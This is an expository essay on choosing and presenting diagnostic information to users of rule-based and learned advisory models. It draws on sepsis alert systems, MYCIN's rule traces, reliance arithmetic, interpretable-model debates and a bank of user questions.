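# Selecting and presenting diagnostic information to users of data-driven models

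## The user's decision and the information that could help

Many computer programs give advice about single cases, such as whether a patient is developing a dangerous condition, whether a borrower will repay, or what the answer to a typed question is. Some of these programs are rule-based systems, which apply if-then rules that people wrote. Others are data-driven models, also called learned models, whose behaviour engineers fit to a large set of past examples. Both kinds of program can give wrong advice, and the user has to decide what to do with it. Diagnostic information is anything that appears beside a model's output to help the user judge whether the output is right, and a display is a particular way of presenting this information.

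*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) in an American community hospital. This data-driven model warns physicians when a patient may have sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs and often kills. A physician can accept the warning by confirming that the patient has sepsis, reject it by dismissing the alert, or check it by pausing the alert until more information comes in.

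Before TREWS, the same hospital used a rule-based alert that fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (a set of signs such as fever and a fast pulse) and one criterion for organ dysfunction. A physician who doubted that alert could in principle check each criterion. TREWS uses many input features, which are separate items of data such as a heart rate or a laboratory value. Its developers fitted a risk score to five years of records from three hospitals, and no short list of thresholds can explain the score.

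Accepting every warning would be a poor policy. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. A more widely used model, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025, according to its vendor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. With the alarm threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Even a false warning may be useful, since a one-in-five chance of sepsis may justify checking on the patient, but it does not justify treating everyone flagged.

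Rejecting every warning is no better, and it happens mostly through neglect. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. True warnings therefore went unread along with false ones. The commentary attributes the low rate as much to fatigue and workload as to the model.

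### Information about the output and information about the model

The TREWS page listed the measurements that had gone into the patient's score and starred those that mattered most. This information is about a single output, the warning for one patient, and it changes with the next patient. A physician whom Henry and colleagues interviewed wanted information about the model in general, which is the same for every patient on the ward. The physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to derive and validate the system, and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating".

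*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who make decisions with a model's help, distinguishes information about a single prediction from information about the model as a whole. The first kind includes the model's confidence in the prediction, the features that weighed most in it, and similar past cases with their known outcomes. The second kind includes the model's overall accuracy, its documentation, and facts about its training data.

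A user can learn from an accuracy figure of 80% how often to expect an error, but not where the errors fall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that a user who relies only on past performance will defer to whichever party has the better record, and so can never do better than that party. General information becomes useful for a single case once the user can connect it with something visible in the case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override the setting when they recognise a snowy scene. Wong and colleagues found that the Epic sepsis model did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and they think it probably detects infections acquired outside hospital better than those acquired in it. A physician who knew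 this might likewise give less weight to a low score for a patient in the third week of a stay.

The 20 clinicians in the TREWS interviews said they were influenced by their own experience of the system, colleagues' endorsements and validation studies. They mostly were not looking for reasons for the particular output. None of them fully understood the model, and they did not think that following its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. Time pressure also kept them from exploring the feature information. The sample was small and came from one unusually receptive hospital, and some of the researchers had developed the system. The interviews also record only what clinicians believed had influenced them, so they do not show whether those influences improved their decisions.

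### A thousand cases

Suppose a physician and a model each judge the same 1,000 patients. The physician forms her own view before she sees the model's, and the correct judgment for every patient becomes known later.

| | Physician right | Physician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| **Model wrong** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Left to herself the physician is right 700 times. If she always accepts the model she is right 800 times.

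Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. The physician who accepts everything overrelies 200 times, and in 100 of those cases she gives up a right answer of her own. Underreliance means rejecting a right output. A physician who follows only her own judgement underrelies 200 times. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A physician who suspects that a warning is false but treats the patient anyway meets only the first requirement.

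Studies count these errors differently. Some count every acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance, which gives 200 for the always-accepting physician. Others count only the cases in which the person started out right and then accepted the model's wrong output, which gives 100. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, uses the narrower count. Its teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped.

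A display that only helps the physician choose between her own answer and the model's can add at most 100 right decisions to the 800 she would get by always accepting the model's answer. On a yes-or-no question such as sepsis, she and the model disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 300 cases. The model is right in 200 of these and the physician in the other 100. If she always chose correctly between the two answers, she would be right 900 times.

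Such a display cannot help in the 100 cases where the physician and the model agree on the wrong answer, because their agreement gives her no reason to look again. The question-answering teams had a similar problem. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which the team failed to adopt correct advice rose to 64.5%. To get these cases right, the physician needs new evidence, perhaps a blood test, or a display that points out a fact about the patient she had overlooked.

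Even the figure of 900 depends on hindsight. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded respect. The model gives the same recommendation for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If appropriate reliance depends on outcomes, the loan officer should have followed the model once and overruled it once, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a user should accept the model's output whenever the model can be expected to do better than the user would. A physician can therefore be right to accept a warning that later proves false. The outcome-graded standard is still practical for experiments, because an experimenter who knows the answers can score it. But 900 should be read as an upper limit, and how close a real user can come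 to it depends on how many of the model's errors show some sign that a person could notice beforehand.

A person and a model achieve complementary performance when they decide better together than either does alone. In the example, that means more than 800 right decisions. A physician who makes 780 with the model's help improves on the 700 she makes alone, but the hospital would get more right decisions by always following the model. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

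Relying on a model well does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the model is right, and they classify the image themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. They rely on the model equally well, so the 27-point difference comes from their own skill.

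Complementary performance does not show that a display helped. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's advice. People and the model together did better than either alone in every condition, including the one without explanations. Adding explanations brought no detectable improvement, although there was still considerable room for one.

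### Why trust is not the goal

Designers often say they want users to trust a model. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance means acting on that party's advice. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about trust and reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

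The larger difficulty is that more trust, even when it does change behaviour, need not improve decisions. Return to the 300 disagreements. Let *a* be the share of the 200 cases in which the physician switches to the model's right answer, and *b* the share of the 100 cases in which she gives up her own right answer for the model's wrong one. Assuming that she never abandons an answer on which she and the model agree, the number of right decisions is

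600 + 200*a* + 100(1 − *b*).

A display that increases trust in every output raises both *a* and *b*. If both start at 0.5, she is right 750 times. If both rise to 0.8, she is right 780 times, and if both reach 1, she is back to accepting every output blindly and is right 800 times. The whole gain comes from this model being right more often than this physician. If the two groups were swapped, so that only the model was right in 100 cases and only the physician in 200, raising both *a* and *b* from 0.5 to 1 would reduce her correct decisions from 750 to 700.

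A physician beats the model's 800 only when 2*a* − *b* is greater than 1, which requires *a* to be greater than *b*. For example, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4 give a total of 840. The total alone can mislead here too. A physician with *a* = *b* = 0.8 and one with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 both score 780, although the first treats right and wrong advice alike and the second follows right advice more often than wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy cannot show whether people improved by following advice more or by getting better at telling good advice from bad. It cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people follow advice more without making them better at spotting bad advice.

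It is better to aim for the right amount of trust than for more trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces this idea to research on the operators of industrial automation, where trust counts as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. But trust in a system as a whole is too coarse for decisions about single outputs. Suppose the physician knows the model is right 80% of the time and therefore sides with it in a random 80% of their disagreements. Her trust matches the model's record exactly, but she scores 780, which is worse than accepting everything.

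Diagnostic information can sometimes help users by lowering their trust in a model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, discuss a teacher-evaluation system whose rating of one teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system used only students' test scores. If the school's administrators had known this, they could have discounted the rating.

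### Users and other audiences

The user is the person who acts on a single output. Other people also need to understand models, but the information that serves them well may not help the user much. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a project from the 1990s in which researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, simple enough to read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A view of the model's overall behaviour exposes this fault to a developer, who can then remove it. A physician at the bedside cannot repair the model, but she needs to know that its low risk estimate is unsafe to rely on when her patient has asthma.

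In lending, people in different roles need different information. An auditor or regulator examines many decisions to establish whether a lender treats groups of applicants fairly or meets its legal duty to explain refusals. An applicant who has been turned down may want to know what to change to succeed next time. The loan officer has to judge whether this applicant will repay, and cannot determine whether the model's recommendation was correct just from learning that a higher income would have reversed it.

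The user also has less time than a developer or an auditor, and usually no say in how the model works. Clinicians entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of TREWS alerts, while they were looking after other patients. They could check each warning against the patient's condition, because the hospital's version of TREWS sent an alert only after the patient showed signs that a physician could verify in person. A person reading a chatbot's answer may have nothing comparable to check it against.

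## Why the choice is harder than for rule-based systems

Physicians faced the same decision in the 1970s, when Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a rule-based system that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its roughly 600 rules came from specialists in infectious disease. Physicians consulted it by typing answers to a long series of questions, and if they doubted the program, they could ask to see the rules it was using. Those rules turned out to be an incomplete explanation even for MYCIN, and designers of data-driven models have nothing equally obvious to show.

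### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. When a rule contained a condition it could not yet evaluate, settling that condition became a new goal, with its own rules to try. If no rule could settle the condition, the program asked the physician. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly the rule's conditions supported it, with 1 meaning certainty.

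*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with the program MYCIN about bacteria in a patient's blood. MYCIN had already established that the organism was Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. MYCIN printed its current goal, to determine the organism's category, and then the rule it was trying, number 37. The display separated the three conditions already established from the one still open. Under this rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

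A second WHY moved the display up one level, showing that the program needed the category because rule 3 used it to identify the organism. The user could also move down with the command HOW. When the user asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). When the user asked the same about the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question where the user had entered the result.

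MYCIN generated these explanations from its rules and a record of the consultation, so it needed no separate store of them. Scott and colleagues call this record a history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the rules the program tried for it and the condition on which any of them failed. WHY moved one step up the tree, and HOW moved down it. The program printed rules in English by filling in templates. The researchers composed all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, so one template per function was enough to translate any rule, including rules they added later.

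A rule trace, which lists the rules behind a conclusion, could help a physician catch an error. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes an exchange about J. Smith, a patient with meningitis, in which MYCIN asked whether Smith was a compromised host (had weakened defences against infection). The user typed WHY three times. The trace showed that if the user answered "no", the program would conclude with certainty that Smith was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received corticosteroids. It would then rule out a line of evidence that pointed to *E. coli*. A physician who knew that Smith was taking steroids could see from these rules that answering "no" would put a false fact into the program.

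Designers had good reasons to show the rule trace. One command displayed one rule with a handful of conditions, and physicians could read it because specialists had supplied the content in medical terms. The rules in the trace were also the ones that had produced the conclusion. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that a programmer who writes explanations by hand may later change the program and forget to update the text, whereas an explanation generated from the program always matches it.

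The choice was also partly an accident. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP because he needed it for debugging. The group then noticed that an English version would be useful to physicians, and a colleague, Randall Davis, developed the command into WHY and HOW. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017), which covers 217 papers on systems that give advice, reports that people without expertise often found chains of rules hard to understand, and that in many cases the chains still served only to support debugging.

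### What the rule trace left out

A program has to carry out steps that a physician would never think of as steps. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Advisor, a program that helped physicians set the dose of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. When a patient had myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the trace showed that the program had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Three of these four steps are record keeping. The physician needed to know that the program was about to lower the dose, but the only hint of this in the trace was the factor of 0.67. The trace was accurate, but Swartout judged that the record-keeping steps were more likely to confuse a physician than to help.

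The trace also omitted the medical reason for each rule. Clancey's example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this because it could apply the rule correctly without it. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A physician needs the missing reason when a patient is unusual. If a six-year-old's life is in danger and the child cannot take other antibiotics, the physician has to weigh the infection against stained teeth, which the rule does not mention.

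Clancey later wrote that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and that a better label would have described them as representations of what three particular doctors knew. But when the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, even they very often could not, or gave slow and tentative answers.

Adding the reasons means choosing which ones to include, because a causal explanation has no natural end. One can explain that tetracycline discolours teeth because it binds to bone, then describe the molecules involved, and soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, since they already accept that a drug should not cause lasting harm. He concludes that an explanation has to connect with something its reader already understands, so the right level of detail depends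 on the reader. A satisfying explanation can even be false. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule, which is correct.

MYCIN's explanations also omitted the reason for the order of its questions and the purpose of each condition. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which the researchers had entered them, so if it asked about alcohol before steroids, the reason was often just that one rule had a lower number. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. It included age only because the program was built on the assumption that younger patients were not alcoholics, yet the trace listed age and alcoholism as if they had the same role. Clancey found that certainty factors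 in rules about causes generally mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of treating a disease in case it was present, so a physician who read 0.4 as a 40% chance would have misunderstood it.

Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. His system, XPLAIN, generates the advisory program from a model of medical facts and a set of general principles. In the model, too much digitalis, too little potassium and too much calcium all raise the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Raised automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm disturbance. One of the principles concerns the toxic effects of drugs. If a finding and a high dose of a drug both contribute to the same danger, the program should check for the finding and lower the dose when it is present.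 XPLAIN searches the medical facts for everything that fits this principle, finds low potassium and high calcium, writes a check for each, and stores the match.

When a user asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN can print the causal chain from low potassium to fibrillation and the resulting cut in dose. If the user then asks about calcium, it prints a shorter explanation that refers back to the one about potassium. This solved much of the problem of missing justifications, but only because people had written down the medical facts and principles the program was built from.

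### What users said they wanted

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions as they arose. Some asked how the program calculated a quantity, which a trace can answer. Others asked for a justification, such as why the dose should fall temporarily. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Still others did not understand the program's questions. One was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not analyse them statistically, but they show that users ask many questions the rules cannot answer.

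A larger survey confirmed that physicians wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while simulating physicians' thought processes scored 0.64. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, which means that physicians thought perfection unnecessary, though they were not indifferent to accuracy. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other physicians approached replied. The item on explanation also did not specify what an explanation should contain, so a physician who wanted a rule trace and one who wanted a physiological reason would have given the same rating.

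In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three types of explanation: a trace of the steps, a justification of the reasoning behind them, and an account of the system's overall strategy. Justification changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most, which agrees with Clancey's and Swartout's diagnosis of what the trace lacked. But Ye and Johnson measured whether the auditors found the advice more acceptable, and a good justification may make wrong advice more acceptable too. They expect their results to apply in other fields where users cannot readily verify a decision, and in those fields users are least able to notice that a persuasive justification supports a wrong conclusion.

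The experiment also used a simulation rather than a working system. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues regard this as a general limitation of the earlier studies. They add that experts and novices choose different types of explanation, so the preference of 20 practising auditors may not hold for trainees.

### Weights of evidence: a halfway case

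Between hand-written rules and modern learned models stands a type of statistical system whose numbers come from data but whose reasoning a person can follow on paper. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984), in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, describe one for patients with dyspepsia, or persistent indigestion. Each finding has a weight of evidence, which depends on how much more common the finding is among patients with a disease than among patients without it. If *P*(finding | disease) is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, the weight is

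100 × ln [*P*(finding | disease) / *P*(finding | no disease)].

Positive weights count for the disease and negative weights against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of patients at a clinic have an ulcer. The odds are then 1 to 4, and the starting score is 100 × ln(1/4) = −139. A new patient has three relevant findings.

| Finding | Share of ulcer patients | Share of other patients | Ratio | Weight |
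|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at night | 60% | 20% | 3 | +110 |
| Relief from food | 50% | 25% | 2 | +69 |
| Pain for less than a month | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −69 |

The total is −139 + 110 + 69 − 69 = −29, which converts back to odds of 0.75 and a probability of about 43%. A physician can see which findings count for an ulcer and which count against it. If she thinks the patient misremembered the pain at night, she can remove its 110 points and see that the probability falls to 20%.

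The 110 points for pain at night, however, come from counting patients rather than from a specialist's judgment, and no reason comes with them. Simple addition also assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. If people with pain at night nearly always also report relief from food, the second finding adds little new information, and the table counts much of the same evidence twice. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones deal with this by adjusting the weights together using logistic regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of inputs to known outcomes. The adjusted weight for relief from food depends on which other findings are in the table, so it no longer measures what that finding is worth by itself, although readers will naturally take it that way.

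### What changes with learned models

The most capable learned models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes the result on. A program can print every step of this calculation, as MYCIN printed its rules, but the printout has few of the properties that made the rule trace a natural choice.

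The rule trace was short partly because most rules did not apply to a given patient. In a learned model, nearly every input usually has some effect. In a hypothetical lending model with 200 inputs, an applicant's risk score of 100 points might be the sum of five contributions of 6 points each and 195 that average about 0.36. A display of the five largest contributions would account for only 30 points. Another applicant could have the same top five but a score of 60, because the small contributions were lower. The designer must decide how many contributions to show, with no natural cutoff.

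Even a list of every contribution may not resemble anything a person would recognise as a reason. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, discusses a spam filter that gives each word a weight, including ordinary words such as "our" and "click". A person recognises an advance-fee fraud by its story, in which a stranger needs help to move a fortune out of the country, but the filter only adds up the weights of words. Burrell also describes a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its internal units may respond to scatters of dark and light points that have no name, rather than to loops and strokes, because training does not have to divide the task as a person would. Swartout had warned that a program's explanations make sense only if its variables stand for concepts the user knows. MYCIN's programmers could choose such variables, but nobody chooses what the units inside a neural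 network stand for.

Burrell distinguishes the mismatch between a model's calculation and human reasoning from two other sources of opacity, which are companies keeping their models secret and users lacking the training to read code. Publishing a model removes the secrecy and education may remove the lack of training, but the mismatch would remain.

Even when people can understand a link that a model has learned, nobody may be able to justify it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable if people cannot grasp how it reaches its outputs, and nonintuitive if they can see the relationships it uses but not why those relationships should hold. Suppose a lending model adds 12 points of risk when an applicant fills in the form in capital letters. A loan officer can easily understand the rule, but she cannot judge whether it should count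 against a particular applicant, who may have typed in capitals because of poor eyesight. A fuller description of the model will not help, because the description is already complete. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how and why they built a model as they did. The rule about tetracycline also lacked a reason inside the program, but a physician could find one in a pharmacology textbook. There may be no established reason for the capital letters rule, and a plausible explanation made up afterwards would be a guess.

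Correlated inputs add a further difficulty because equally accurate models can yield different reasons for their predictions. Blood levels of creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, and in most patients they rise together. For example, three models might predict which patients will need intensive care and raise an alarm at a score of 3. The measurements are on a common scale where 0 is average.

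| Model | Ordinary patient with failing kidneys (creatinine 1.5, urea 1.5) | Dehydrated patient (creatinine 0.5, urea 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × creatinine | 3 | 1 |
| B: 2 × urea | 3 | 4 |
| C: creatinine + urea | 3 | 2.5 |

If nearly all the patients in the test data are like the first one, the three models are about equally accurate. For that patient, a display that accurately shows which inputs each model used would name creatinine for model A, urea for model B and both for model C. A physician could easily take "creatinine" to mean that urea did not matter medically, when it means only that training happened to produce model A. The choice of model matters for the dehydrated patient, whose urea and creatinine levels diverge, because only model B raises an alarm.

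In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where many different models have nearly the same error, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. His example is a search for the best formula that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest, although each leads to a different conclusion about which variables are important. These differences remain even when each model is described accurately, and they add to the disagreements among methods for scoring the inputs of a single model.

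The fidelity of an explanation is how accurately it describes what the model actually computed. A complete list of a neural network's weights has perfect fidelity, but a list of a billion weights, at 1,000 to a page, would fill a million pages. Any explanation that a user can read has to leave almost everything out. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it.

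Suppose that five readable rules reproduce a lending model's decision on 900 of 1,000 applications and imply the opposite decision on the other 100. The designer can hide the rules for those 100, but then the loan officer gets no explanation of the cases that the model handles unusually. The rules may also mislead the officer about the remaining 900, since they may reach the same decision from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to its scores and inferred that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could imitate the scores without revealing how COMPAS computes them.

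Finally, a learned model's output may not show that a case is unlike the training data. Suppose developers fit a sepsis model to data from adults, and a hospital applies it to a two-year-old with a heart rate of 120, which is normal for a toddler but fast for a resting adult. The model returns a raised risk in the same format and to the same number of decimal places as for any other patient. Rule-based systems could also fail outside their field, and Swartout argues for justifications partly because they can show users when this has happened. But a rule-based system's developers usually knew which patients it was meant for and could write a rule that excluded children.

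The developers of a learned model can also add such a check if they think of it in advance. They are less likely to anticipate that a laboratory will change its equipment and that every reading will then be plausible but slightly too high. The user has to learn about the training data from some other source. An American rule on health-record software listed 31 items of background information for predictive models, compared with 13 for conventional decision support.

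### Opaque rule bases and readable learned models

Rule-based systems may be harder to understand than the contrast so far suggests. Each of MYCIN's rules is readable, but someone who reads 600 of them may still be unable to predict what the program will do. Clancey found that some rules existed mostly to control when other rules ran, and that the order of the conditions inside a rule could change its effect, although all the rules looked alike on the page. Swartout thought that some programs might be difficult or even impossible to structure so that a user could understand them. MYCIN's calculations for adjusting doses were too mathematical to write as rules, and the researchers had to adapt that code specially so that the program could explain it.

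A large rule base can therefore be as opaque as a neural network to someone who wants to understand the whole system, such as an auditor or a maintenance engineer. But a user who acts on single outputs needs only the rules behind each one. MYCIN could show a doctor the few of its 600 rules that had produced the conclusion about her patient, without approximation and in terms she knew. Those rules might lack a justification or include some bookkeeping, but they were the actual steps. In a large neural network, the actual steps for a single output may involve most of the network.

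Rudin disputes the contrast, arguing that people should not use an opaque model for important decisions and then try to explain it when they could fit a simple model to the same data and show that. She uses the Rashomon effect to support this. If many different models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. She also holds that complex models often have no significant advantage on data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of previous offences.

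Her example is a list of three rules that a computer learned from criminal records. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but both are right only about two times in three, so their similar accuracy may mainly reflect how hard it is to predict reoffending from such records. Still, a judge can check the three rules against a defendant's file in seconds and see that they take no account of, say, a recent serious illness.

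Broader comparisons support Rudin on data of this kind. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covered 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the more flexible methods predicted no better on average than logistic regression. They did predict better in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, which suggests that their reputation is at least partly due to flawed testing. Logistic regression produces a sum of weighted inputs, much like the table of evidence for the ulcer patient.

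More recent work uses models that can also capture curved relationships. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a named feature. A generalized additive model fits one curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves, so a user can look up how much a patient's age contributed to the output. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A readable model can still be less accurate, so a developer has to test both kinds on their own data. But the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use an opaque model for tabular data.

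The argument for readable models is much weaker for images, sound and free text. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a paper on approving learned models for aircraft, trains and cars, lists linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex data with many dimensions. It rates combinations of decision trees, which do well on many tables, as inefficient on images, and neural networks as effective on high-dimensional data. Images are also hard to interpret pixel by pixel, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. A simple model of a chest X-ray might show that the pixel in row 112 and column 40 added 0.02 to the risk of pneumonia, which a radiologist could not use. Rudin disputes that readable models cannot handle images, and points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. The final step of these networks is readable,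 but they still depend on many layers of unreadable calculation to decide which parts are alike. For open-ended questions to a chatbot, there is no readable model that could replace the neural network.

Where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, choosing it removes the conflict between fidelity and readability, because the display can show the model's actual calculation. The other difficulties remain. A logistic regression can use creatinine when urea would have served equally well, and if its developers fitted it to adults, it will still return a confident number for a two-year-old. It can also learn associations that need justification from outside the model. The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective was readable, and a physician who looked up her patient's asthma would have seen exactly how the model used it, but no warning to disregard it.

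## Choosing what to show, to whom and when

A designer who knows that the pneumonia model gets asthma wrong can add a warning about it. The same screen could also show other information, such as the model's confidence, its accuracy at this hospital, the measurements that most affected its prediction, and similar patients, but no physician on a busy ward will read it all. One workable approach is to consider what users can do and what they ask, then keep the items that could change a decision or make an answer easier to check. The designer can then shorten these to a length people will read and decide when each should appear.

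### What users can do and what they ask

Information is useful only if it bears on a choice the user has. A physician who gets a sepsis alert can confirm, dismiss or pause it, order a blood test, or go and look at the patient. A loan officer can approve an application, refuse it or, at some banks, ask for another document. A note that the applicant's income figure is two years old is more useful to an officer who can ask for a new payslip than to one who cannot.

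Sometimes the user accepts the output and needs information to decide how to act on it. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports an example from a designer of supply-chain software. When the software predicts a late delivery, the manager needs to know why, because she can't do anything about a delay caused by weather but may be able to solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

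Liao and her co-authors also compiled a bank of questions that users of learned models typically ask. They drafted it by working out which question each existing method of explaining models could answer, then discussed the draft with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who added questions from their own products. The bank has nine main types of question, which a loan officer might phrase as follows.

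| Type | Loan officer's question | Information that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whose loans did the model learn from? | Source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 70 mean, and how should I use it? | Scope and intended use of the output |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, or the uncertainty of this prediction |
| How | What does it consider in general? | Main features or rules |
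| Why | Why is this applicant high risk? | Features that counted most, or similar applicants |
| Why not | Why is she not low risk? | Features that separate her from low-risk applicants |
| What if | What if she borrowed half as much? | The recalculated score |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would make her low risk? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How far could her income rise without changing the result? | The range of values that gives the same output |

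The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted these types. Another 22 were specific to one product. The remaining 24 concerned matters such as how the system changes over time, what experience other people have had with it and what a term means.

The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and said users asked them mostly after a surprising output. They repeatedly put performance at the bottom. Some thought a figure from test data might not match users' experience, and that small differences in accuracy would not change users' behavior. These rankings are second-hand, because the interviewees were designers rather than users, and all worked at one company. The clinicians who worked with TREWS, the sepsis warning system, said validation studies had influenced them more than reasons for a particular output.

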